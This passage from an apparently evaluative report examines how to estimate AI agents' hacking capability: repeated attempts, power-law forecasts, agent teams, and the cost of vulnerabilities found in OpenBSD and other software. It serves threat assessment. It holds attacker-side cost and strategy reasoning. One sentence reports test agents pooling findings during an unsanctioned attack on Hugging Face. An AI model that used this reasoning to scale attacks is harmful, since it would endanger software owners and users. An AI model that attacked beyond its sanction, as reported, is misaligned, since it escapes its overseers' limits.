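| 50 | 50% | 99% |

After two attempts per program, agents have exploited nearly the same number of programs in both collections, but after fifty, they have exploited twice as many in one as in the other. Whenever success rates differ between targets, using the average rate in the formula overestimates how many targets agents will exploit, and the error grows as the rates differ more.

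This makes it hard to extrapolate from the sweep by Carlini and colleagues, in which Mythos Preview achieved ten complete takeovers with a single run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. That result fits each of the following three cases, which predict different totals for 100 runs at each entry point. If every entry point had the same success rate of one in 700, those runs would be expected to break about 930 of them. If 100 entry points had a rate of 10% and the rest had a rate of zero, the runs would break about 100. If every run succeeded at ten entry points and none succeeded at the others, the runs would break only those ten.

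Anthropic could largely distinguish between these possibilities with only 100 more runs, ten at each of the ten entry points where the model succeeded. If the model always succeeds at those entry points, all 100 runs would succeed. If they came from a group with a 10% success rate, about ten runs would succeed. If the rate is one in 700 everywhere, probably none would. Anthropic would also need to repeat runs on a random sample of the entry points where the model failed, because the ten successes provide little information about targets with much lower success rates.

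Less severe results give some idea of what the model might achieve with more runs. Anthropic graded each program's worst crash on five levels, with complete control at the top. Mythos Preview reached the lowest two levels 595 times, and the third and fourth only a handful of times. The model could therefore crash something at many entry points in one run. We don't know how many of those crashes it could develop into complete control with more runs, and some flaws may not allow it at all.

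Irregular's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are easier to interpret because they report two kinds of figure. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. If the success rate were 59% on every scenario, five attempts at any one of them would all fail only about 1% of the time. The remaining scenario is therefore probably much harder than the others, unless Irregular made very few attempts at it. If the model has no chance of completing that scenario, its average on the other nine is about 66%, and at least one of three attempts at a typical one of those would succeed about 96% of the time.

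The results divide even more sharply on Irregular's suite of 22 shorter challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. It averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so the two challenges it never solved must be in the remaining group, evasion, where it averaged 52%. More attempts can't improve on the 100% averages. They might still help in evasion, but the newer model barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol's 51% average there.

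GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, Irregular's set using real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy ones, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. It did better on Hard than on Medium, which suggests that expert predictions are only a rough guide to an agent's chances. The Elite result is hard to use in a threat assessment because Irregular doesn't publish the number of Elite challenges or the number of attempts at each. Without those numbers, a reader can't calculate the highest success rate consistent with the failures.

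### Power laws and forecasts

Brown and colleagues found that repeated attempts at a set of problems kept producing new solutions, but much more slowly than the formula for a single problem predicts, and Schaeffer and colleagues explained why.

If an attack's chance of success per attempt is spread evenly across targets from 0% to 100%, the share of targets that survives k attempts is exactly 1 ÷ (k + 1), which is about 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. If every target instead had the average rate of 50%, only about one in a thousand would survive ten attempts. With the even spread, the easy targets are exploited almost immediately, and further progress depends on the hard ones.

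Doubling the number of attempts in this example roughly halves the share still standing. A relationship of this form is a power law. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general version, for a large number of attempts:

share of targets still unsolved ≈ constant × k^(−α)

The exponent α depends on how many targets have success rates close to zero. In the evenly spread example, it is 1. In a collection with more very hard targets, it might be 0.5, and the attacker would have to quadruple the number of attempts to halve the number of survivors.

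Schaeffer and colleagues checked their explanation against small language models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems and researchers' repeated attempts to make leading models answer 159 harmful requests. For each individual problem or request, the chance of continued failure shrank exponentially, as the simple formula predicts. The power law appeared only in the averages across problems or requests. One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow the power law. Every request succeeded against it within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no very hard cases to slow the decline in the average failure rate.

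The threat is hard to assess because the forecast depends on the targets whose success rates are too low to measure. A target with a 0.5% success rate will survive 100 attempts about 61% of the time, and will then look the same as a target that can't be exploited. Schaeffer and colleagues handle this by fitting a curve to the whole spread of success rates, requiring it to place the right share of targets in the range too low to measure, and then using it to simulate larger numbers of attempts. On artificial data with a known answer, their error in the exponent was about a tenth of the error from fitting a straight line to the averages.

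*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tests methods that use between 1 and 100 attempts per problem on average to predict success over as many as 1,000. It checks the predictions against 10,000 real attempts at each problem. Security evaluators can seldom run that many. At $85 per run, 10,000 attempts at The Last Ones would cost $850,000.

The power law also may not hold for software in general. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that it arises partly because people deliberately design benchmarks to range from easy to hard, and partly because researchers prefer to report interesting patterns. Real browsers and mail servers were not chosen to form a smooth range of difficulty. This uncertainty matters less when extrapolating from 100 attempts per target to 200, but a forecast for 100,000 depends on whether the targets that seem impossible have a success rate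 of one in 10,000 or zero, and 100 attempts at each are too few to tell.

### When attempts share a mistake

The formula requires attempts to be independent. Even if copies of one model think alike, their attempts on a given target are independent when each copy starts afresh with the same instructions, because one copy's result doesn't affect another's. A blind spot that all the copies share makes p low for that target. An evaluator who takes p from other targets, where the blind spot doesn't matter, can therefore overestimate the chance of success.

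Real dependence arises when attempts share something that could have turned out differently. Suppose one agent reads a program and writes a plan, and 100 others follow it. Half of all plans are good and give each follower a 20% chance of success. The other half omit the one file that matters and give no chance. The average rate is 10%, from which the formula predicts near-certain success over 100 attempts. The actual chance is about 50%, because at least one follower will almost certainly succeed if the plan is good, and none can if it is bad. An evaluator who tests 100 followers of one plan will learn a lot about that plan but very little about the next one. The solution is to count the planner and its followers as one attempt, and to rerun the whole system from the beginning several times.

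Different attempts can also find the same bug. Carlini and colleagues directed each agent to a different file partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. Duplicates don't hurt an attacker who needs only one way in, but an evaluator who wants to know how many flaws a model can find has to exclude them from the count.

An attacker may also do better than the formula predicts by varying the approach. If a hundred attempts with one set of instructions fail, other instructions, a different scaffold or another company's model may work on the first try. The limits calculated from failures therefore apply only to the exact system tested. Removing the token cap alone was enough for GPT-5.5 to solve one of AISI's longest narrow tasks on every attempt, which it had not done with 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

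### When the model nearly always succeeds

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a company network that had no deliberately planted way in and whose security design experts had reviewed. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also gives the times and costs below.

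| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Excluding that run is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with what the model was doing. At 95% confidence, 11 successes in 11 runs imply a true success rate of at least 76%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure lowers the minimum to 66%.

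For GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78%. Even at that lowest plausible rate, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 95% with two attempts and 99% with three. Making a hundred attempts at this network instead of three would therefore add almost nothing to the chance of getting in. An attacker with a model this reliable would gain more by sending the other 97 agents to different targets.

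Running many attempts at once can still save time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of the median time and cost. An attacker who started 12 agents at once and stopped them all when the first succeeded could expect to finish in roughly that time. At the spending rates these figures imply, the 12 agents would cost perhaps $600 to $700 in total, about four times as much as a typical single run. On a live network, the extra agents would also create more activity for defenders to notice.

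The two Astra models can be compared by time and cost but not by success rate, because both succeeded in every completed run. The newer model was almost three times as fast and cost about 60% less. AISI had the same problem with success rates in its narrow tests, where Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with only 2.5 million tokens. Once a model reaches 100%, more attempts give a more precise estimate of its reliability but don't show how much harder a task it could solve.

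Repetition also can't correct a fault that every run shares. A setup error on Zero Energy gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. All 23 successful runs started with this advantage, so they are strong evidence of what an attacker with a foothold could do, but much weaker evidence about an attacker without one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

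AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and nobody was defending the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, but its true success rate could still be well above zero. If it had 12 attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, the rate could be as high as 22%, which would give an attacker a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. According to Thesis9, AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Even at 22%, Sol would be far less likely than GPT-6.2 Astra to succeed in a single attempt, but over ten attempts the two models could be almost equally dangerous to this network.

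## Testing agents that work together

An evaluator can estimate pass@k for teams by counting each team as one attempt. This gives the chance that at least one of k teams succeeds, but it doesn't show whether cooperating helped the agents. A team of ten will usually beat a single agent simply because ten agents try more things, so a fair test compares the team with ten agents working separately.

If one agent working alone has a 2% chance of exploiting a program, ten agents working separately have an 18% chance of at least one success. Cooperation therefore helps only if a team of ten succeeds more than 18% of the time. A team that succeeds 10% of the time does worse than ten separate agents, even though its success rate is five times that of a single agent.

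### Anthropic's team of 45

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic asked 45 agents to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them received the same prompt and shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported vulnerability was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic also ran independent agents, each assigned to a different section of the code.

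With Claude Mythos Preview as the model, the team found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The team used about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability and the independent agents about 310,000, so the team looks three times as efficient.

Much of that advantage comes from where the agents looked. Anthropic had told the independent agents to search each project's core directories, while the team could search wherever it expected to find flaws most easily, and about half of its finds were outside the core code. Counting only the team's 130 or so finds in core code, but all of its tokens, the team used about 200,000 tokens per vulnerability. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this measure. The remaining difference favours the team, but the independent agents made only 21 finds, so chance could just about explain it.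 However, the measure understates the team's efficiency in core code, because it includes tokens the team spent elsewhere.

The experiment lacks a comparison group of 45 independent agents with 27 million tokens and permission to search anywhere. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the total of 266 came from cooperation and how much from a larger budget and a wider search. The total also depends on an AI arbiter's judgment, which is a weaker check than a program that confirms a crash.

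Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets of results. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but the team found 254 flaws that the independent agents missed, while the independent agents found only nine that the team missed. The team's rate of discovery stayed roughly constant throughout the run, so it would probably have found many more than 266 with more tokens. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, as a team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 vulnerabilities.

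Anthropic expects cooperation to prove the better method eventually, because the agents in the team built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, accepts that the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token but argues that this kind of search understates the value of teamwork. An agent reading one piece of code can find a flaw confined to it without help, but an attack that links several flaws may need one agent to tell another what to look for. This is plausible, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test it.

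### Why several small teams can beat many separate agents

Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on 12 tasks, ranging from mathematical proofs to exploit development. Each task had a verifier that could score every submission. Their main model was Qwen3.8-27B, and each agent worked for 12 hours, or six on the security task. They ran 100 agents either separately or in ten teams of ten, and kept the best score from each arrangement. On four tasks they also tried one team of 100.

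Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. The evidence on very large teams is limited, since the researchers ran only one or two teams of 100 per task. Those teams were also at a disadvantage because the forum index listed only the newest and unread posts.

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for the best of N separate results. If scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then on average:

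expected best score = mean + standard deviation × a(N)

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from run to run. The factor a(N) depends only on the number of results and grows slowly. It is 0 for one result, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. Going from ten results to a hundred therefore costs ten times as much and raises the expected best score by only about one standard deviation.

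An attacker who groups 100 agents into ten teams gets ten results instead of a hundred, and so gives up the small gain in the expected best score that the extra results would bring. If teamwork raises the average score by more than about one standard deviation, and the teams' scores vary as much as the individual agents' scores did, the best team should outscore the best lone agent. A single team of 100 produces only one result, so its expected score is the team average, with no benefit from picking the best of several runs.

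The security task came from ExploitBench and involved a browser vulnerability that developers patched in 2024. The table applies the formula to it.

| | 100 separate agents | Ten teams of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | 3.75 | 5.40 |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Number of results | 100 | 10 |
| a(N) | 2.508 | 1.539 |
| Predicted best score | 5.63 | 6.82 |
| Measured best score | 6.00 | 7.00 |

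For the separate agents, the prediction is 3.75 + 0.75 × 2.508, or about 5.6. For the teams, it is 5.40 + 0.92 × 1.539, or about 6.8. The predicted gain from teamwork is therefore 21%, compared with a measured gain of 17%.

*ExploitBench* (Lee, 2026) divides the exploitation of V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, into 16 milestones, from running the faulty line of code to taking full control of the target. The best team passed only seven, so neither arrangement came close to a complete exploit.

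The measured gain of 17% is a difference of one milestone, between the best team's score of 7 and the best single agent's score of 6. If every score is a whole number, Wang and colleagues' published averages imply that only one of the ten teams reached 7 and about three of the hundred agents reached 6. If that one team had stopped a milestone earlier, the measured gain would have been zero. The difference between the means is much more reliable. The average team scored 5.40, while the best of ten separate agents scored 4.98 on average, so cooperation helped this model when the number of agents was equal.

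Cooperation didn't help a stronger model on the same task. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, separate agents were ahead of teams until both reached the maximum of 16. Changing the model raised the best score from 7 to 16, a far larger effect than cooperation had. Wang and colleagues found more generally that teams add little where a single agent already scores high, because there is little left to gain.

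The formula is a rough guide. It correctly predicted whether teams would win on 9 of the 12 tasks, but it predicted poorly where a few failed runs inflated the standard deviation. It applies to graded scores. If agents simply succeed or fail, the evaluator needs pass@k instead, and a team of ten has to beat ten separate agents whatever the total budget.

### Small-model teams against a frontier model

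An attacker with a fixed budget can also choose between many weak agents and a few strong ones. Wang and colleagues compared teams of Qwen3.8-27B agents with GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost. They put each Qwen agent's share of the hardware cost at about $18, or $22 on one task, so a team of ten cost about as much as one or two Sol agents.

Eight tasks had enough Sol runs for a comparison. On four of them, the best of several small-model teams beat the best of five Sol agents at the same total price. On the proof task, for example, the best of eight teams scored 52.0 out of 100 and the best of five Sol agents scored 47.9, although a single Sol agent beat a single team. Sol's scores were high but often varied little between runs, so extra runs added little. The small-model teams started lower but varied more, so they had more to gain from extra runs.

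If the small model is priced at list rates per token, it wins on six of the eight tasks instead of four. The security task was not among the eight, so the comparison doesn't show whether teams of agents running a small open-weight model could match Sol at developing exploits.

### How cooperation fails

Letting copies of one model talk to one another doesn't reliably make their ideas more varied. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive, over half decided to build either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another. A team of agents searching for vulnerabilities could likewise all choose the same promising file.

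Notes can make this worse by spreading a good idea too quickly. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, nine agents searched for a hidden source of groundwater contamination. After one agent posted a better answer, six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. In the two runs where the researchers could check, about a third of the experiments that agents announced were repeats of one a teammate had tried minutes earlier. Copying a good answer helps a small team catch up with its best member, but it ends a large team's search early. The researchers think this is why scores fell when they enlarged a team from 64 agents to 100.

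Agents also fail to share the facts that matter. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts that the others didn't, and together these favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%. In security work, one agent might notice that a program trusts a certain file, and another that outsiders can change that file. Neither observation looks important alone, and the team will miss the flaw if either agent doesn't share what it noticed.

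False reports can do damage as well. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to make decisions based on reports from four others, one of which lied at a set rate. At higher rates, the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Honest mistakes can also affect a security team, since an agent that wrongly reports a file as safe can stop nine others from looking at it.

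Discussion can even make a team perform worse than its best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss questions for four rounds and then vote. On standard question benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. Telling them who the expert was didn't close the gap, because the agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. Larger teams did worse. The tendency to compromise also meant that a single saboteur could do little harm.

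This finding applies less to tasks with a good verifier. A team can run an exploit to see whether it works, so it doesn't have to vote. The finding applies more to flaws in permissions and business rules, where agents may have only one another's opinions to go on.

Cooperation is hardest when agents depend on one another's work. Anthropic's vulnerability search largely avoided this problem, since an agent that missed a flaw didn't hinder the others. When the company asked teams to build a computer game together, the share of code contributions merged into the shared program fell as teams grew from 10 agents to 80, most steeply for two older models. With 80 agents, teams using those models submitted 876 and 980 contributions and merged few of them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most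 of its work. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

### When sharing progress pays

The best evidence that cooperation helps comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on 25 unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, with no instructions. Teams of five solved 8.0% of games on average, compared with 2.2% for the best of five agents working separately. Matching the teams took 33 separate agents and 4.9 times as many tokens.

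The gain came from only four of the games, since most were too hard for this model in any arrangement. On one of those four, 64 separate agents all failed, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. Even at the highest success rate that 64 failures plausibly allow, five separate agents would have had only about a 21% chance of at least one success. An upper limit on success calculated from single agents' failures therefore doesn't apply to a team of the same agents.

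Park and colleagues also found that this advantage depends on each agent having enough budget to explore on its own. Separate agents were ahead until each had written roughly 400,000 tokens, because teams spend part of their early effort on coordination. In a test on two of the games, five agents sharing one agent's budget did worse than a single agent using all of it.

The agents also need a way to tell whether they are making progress. A game confirms each completed level, so agents know which of their teammates' ideas to adopt. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the feedback doesn't reliably show which partial solution is better, a team of two beat a single attempt but did no better than two separate attempts. Exploit development sometimes provides clear feedback, since an agent can often see that it has triggered a crash or gained some control over the program, but a search for flaws in business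 rules provides much less.

### Team designs on security tasks

Two studies of security tasks give less reason to expect large gains. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) tested five designs on 20 small vulnerable programs. They tested each design with three models, with and without access to the source code, for a total of 600 runs. A run counted as a success only if an automatic check confirmed the vulnerability. The cost per run in the table is calculated from the success rates and the published cost per success.

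| Design | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.03 | $0.058 |
| Three separate agents, best result kept | 64.2% | $0.09 | $0.143 |
| Three agents that vote | 45.8% | $0.10 | $0.212 |
| Central planner and specialists | 36.7% | $0.04 | $0.115 |
| Planner plus a second branch | 51.7% | $0.08 | $0.155 |

The three separate agents and the three that voted cost almost the same per run, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of voting. Voting lowered the success rate by 18 points. When the agents worked separately, each tested its own list of suspected flaws, and one correct suspicion was enough. Under voting, each agent could propose only its top suspicion, and the system tested at most two of them, so a correct suspicion that only one agent had could easily go untested.

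The central planner did worst for a similar reason, since the system tested only the planner's first guess. These results are good evidence against discarding ideas before testing them. But they don't show what agents could achieve by sharing findings as they work, because none of the five designs let agents exchange evidence freely. The programs were also only 15 to 44 lines of code each, so a team had little work to divide.

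Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, found that extra roles improved reliability without extending what the model could do. They tested GPT-5 on 30 web security challenges, with three runs per challenge for each setup. An agent working alone, an agent with a second one checking its actions, and a system that added a planner each solved 19 challenges at least once. Across the three setups, successful runs out of 90 rose from 45 to 50 to 53, while the average cost per run fell from $0.90 to $0.64 to $0.59.

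Cost per success therefore fell from $1.80 to about $1.00, so someone attacking many targets could get nearly twice as many successes for the same money. These results suggest that the saving would make little difference to someone with one difficult target and plenty of money. The extra roles also nearly tripled the average run time, from under six minutes to over fifteen.

### Why results differ between tasks

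Studies outside security show that the value of a team of agents depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, team design and task with the same computing budget. Teams ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent, on financial analysis that divides neatly into parts, to 70.0% worse, on planning tasks where each step constrains the next. Adding agents tended to lower the score when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

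None of the tasks involved security, but the pattern suggests that a team's success at searching a large program is weak evidence that a team would help with moving through a network, where each step depends on the last.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of tokens for thinking. On questions that require several facts in sequence, single agents did as well or better across three families of models, except when the researchers made it harder for a single agent to use all the information it was given. That exception may matter in security, because a large program contains far more code than one agent can consider at once.

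Results also conflict on whether a team needs a manager. Wang and colleagues found that teams in which one agent managed nine others did worse than both leaderless teams and separate agents on the three tasks they report. The workers had to wait for instructions and could share findings only through the manager. In the study by Kim and colleagues, however, a centrally managed team achieved the best result, and central checking stopped many individual errors from spreading. An evaluator who tests only one team design and sees no gain therefore can't rule out that agents would benefit from cooperating under another design.

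A team's performance and cost also depend on which models it combines. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recreate programs from their behaviour and documentation. Teams made up entirely of strong models beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much. When a strong lead agent used much cheaper helpers only to explore and plan, the team achieved 47.5% of that gain for 13.9% of the extra cost. When cheap helpers wrote code, the team did worse than a single strong agent. Estimates of an attacker's costs could therefore be too high if they price every agent at the strongest model's rate.

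### Which comparisons are fair

Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of a fair comparison. Giving each agent the same time or number of actions is simple, but agents in a team also use tokens to read and write notes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, team members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as separate agents, depending on the task.

| Comparison | Held equal | Total computing equal? |
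| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, vulnerability search | Model | No |
| Wang and colleagues, teams against separate agents | Number of agents and hours | Not in tokens |
| Wang and colleagues, small model against Sol | Dollars | Equal cost, but different models |
| Park and colleagues, 25 games | Limits per agent | Not in tokens |
| Park and colleagues, two games | Total actions | In actions only |
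| David and Gervais | Limits per run | No, though two designs cost nearly the same |
| Bouchari and colleagues | Maximum steps per run | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Computing budget | Yes |
| Tran and Kiela | Thinking tokens | Yes, for thinking tokens |
| Samway and colleagues | Model, in the main comparison | No |

The two studies that come closest to using equal computing throughout include no security tasks. Unequal comparisons can still be informative. Park and colleagues report how many tokens separate agents needed to match a team, which directly measures the computing required. Samway and colleagues report the gain for each extra dollar, but this doesn't show whether spending the same money on separate attempts would have achieved more.

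Whether teamwork appears to help can depend on whether the comparison uses equal numbers of agents or equal cost, as an invented example shows. Suppose a separate agent costs $20 and succeeds 4% of the time. A team of five succeeds 25% of the time, but its members each use 50% more tokens than a separate agent, so the team costs $150. Two teams have a 44% chance of at least one success, compared with 34% for ten separate agents. But the two teams cost $300, which would pay for 15 separate agents with a 46% chance, so the teams have no advantage at equal cost.

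### The comparison to run

AI developers rarely publish tests of agents working together. They release reports called system cards with new models, but according to Anderson, the only multi-agent evaluations in these cards are some basic tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 and a business simulation called Vending Bench Arena.

To find out whether cooperation adds to the threat, an evaluator should divide a fixed sum of money equally among several arrangements of agents and test them all on the same task. One share pays for single agents with budgets as large as they can use, and another pays for many separate agents with smaller budgets. A further share goes to each of several team sizes, say two, five and ten, and pays for as many teams of that size as it can. One much larger team is worth including if the budget is big enough, although Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it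 would be a poor use of the money.

A team's token total has to include the tokens its members use for notes and those used by any planners, reviewers and arbiters. All the arrangements being compared need the same starting information, permission to search the same code, and the same verifier. Anthropic's experiment shows how much a difference in search area alone can distort the comparison.

The separate agents also have to be unable to communicate. If they share information, the evaluator will credit single agents with a success rate that only a group could achieve. Instructions alone may not prevent this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents under test pooled their findings during an unsanctioned attack on the company Hugging Face in 2026.

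Each arrangement needs to be tested repeatedly, which takes many agents when they work in teams. Ten teams of ten use 100 agents but provide only ten results. Graded milestones can reduce the number of teams needed. With them, ten teams were enough to show that the average team did better than the average agent on Wang and colleagues' security task.

The tasks should include at least one that divides easily and one with a long chain of dependent steps. The evaluator should repeat the comparison for each new model, because a team can look useless when the model is too weak for its agents to produce anything worth sharing, or so strong that one agent is enough.

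If separate agents do as well as teams of every size at equal cost, pass@k for separate attempts is a reasonable estimate of what the model can do on that kind of task. If teams of some size do better, the evaluator should count each run by a team of that size as one attempt when calculating pass@k, and include the whole team's cost in the cost per success.

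## Counting and pricing the vulnerabilities found in real software

Unlike a benchmark, real software doesn't come with a list of right answers. An evaluator who uses agents to search it has to work out which of the agents' reports are real, how many separate flaws they describe, what each flaw cost to find, and how many flaws the agents missed.

### What the OpenBSD search cost

In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues published the cost and results of their thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Claude Mythos Preview first ranked the source files by how likely they were to contain a flaw, and the agents started with the highest-ranked files. The search cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash machines over a network. The run that found it cost under $50, and OpenBSD's developers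 have since patched the flaw.

Anyone searching OpenBSD for a serious flaw would have had to budget for all thousand runs, not just the $50 run that found one, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. Carlini and colleagues make the same point.

The cost per flaw depends on which flaws are counted. If "several dozen" means about 50, each flaw cost up to $400 to find. For someone who could use only the most serious flaw, the cost was up to $20,000.

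Even $20,000 might not be enough to find that flaw again. Suppose a search sends one agent to each file. If the agent with the right file always spots the flaw, one search is enough. If that agent succeeds only one time in ten, finding the flaw will take ten searches on average and cost up to $200,000. Anthropic could learn which case is closer to the truth by sending ten more agents to that file, for about $500.

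Carlini and colleagues describe the total as the cost of the runs, which would exclude the wages of the people who built the scaffold and the fees of the security contractors who check reports before Anthropic sends them to maintainers. Checking can cost more than searching. If a contractor charged $120 an hour and spent five hours on each of 50 findings, the bill would be $30,000. An attacker could avoid much of the checking cost by checking only the most promising findings, but would have to pay to turn them into exploits. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of one exploit, for a publicly known Linux flaw, at under $1,000.

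The price also varies with the target, and OpenBSD was one of the successes. Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel found many memory flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences kept the model from building a working remote exploit for any of them. The model did build several other exploits, but they required an account on the machine, so an attacker without one would have paid for all those scans without gaining access.

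### From raw reports to a count

Agents can produce several times as many reports as there are flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects. Echo ran all three models in the same scaffold and put their reports through the same checks. Running the models cost $355 in total, which the table divides by four different counts.

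| What is counted | Number | Model cost of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw reports | 446 | $0.80 |
| Distinct issues left after filtering | 121 | $2.93 |
| Distinct issues the models rated High or Critical | 55 | $6.45 |
| Issues confirmed at High severity | 31 | $11.45 |

The price of a finding rises 14-fold from the first row to the last, and none of these prices include the cost of checking.

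Echo cut 446 reports to 121 by removing false reports, duplicates, behaviour that the project documents as intended, and issues in code that an attacker can't reach. Duplicates are hard to spot because a single missing check can make a program crash in ten different places, depending on the input, and ten agents may then report what look like ten different flaws. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) notes that it often isn't obvious whether two crashing inputs expose the same vulnerability. One practical rule is to count fixes. If one fix stops all ten crashes, they probably came from one flaw, though this test requires writing the fix first.

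The models' severity ratings were not very reliable. They rated 45% of Echo's issues High or Critical, but only 26% kept that rating after testing. One issue, in a JavaScript package with more than 350 million downloads a month, was rated Low after testing, although GLM-5.3 had rated it Critical, Mythos 5.1 had rated it High, and Sol had treated it as documented behaviour.

Anthropic's ratings held up much better. Its contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues use these figures to suggest that the remaining findings include over a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. However, the 198 probably weren't a random sample, because Anthropic sends its contractors the findings it considers most severe, and agreement could be lower among the rest. Carlini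 and colleagues also don't say whether the contractors saw the model's ratings before giving their own, which could have raised agreement.

The security company Hacktron reported that its own scanner found 27 real flaws in a program called Fider. The scanner rated 20 of them critical or high, but a human reviewer put only six in those categories. The test cost $350, or $17.50 per serious flaw by the scanner's ratings and about $58 by the reviewer's. Only 22% of the scanner's ratings matched the reviewer's, compared with 76% and 71% for two competing products.

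Human review is slow, so published totals often mix checked and unchecked findings. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic had collected 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities from 281 projects by 22 May 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726, or 90.8%, to be real. If the rest were real at the same rate, the total would be about 20,900. Without that assumption, the total could be anywhere from 1,726 to 22,845.

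Such totals are a poor basis for comparing models. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. Anthropic's total is about ten times as large and comes from only slightly more projects. But Anthropic's figure consists mostly of unreviewed candidates, the companies may have searched different software, and SC Media doesn't report how Zhipu checked its findings or how much it spent.

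### Flaws that a tool can't confirm

The reliability of a count depends heavily on the type of flaw. False reports are rare for memory errors, which tools such as AddressSanitizer can confirm. Carlini and colleagues searched FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, in several hundred runs that cost roughly $10,000. They found several important flaws and, when they wrote, no false ones.

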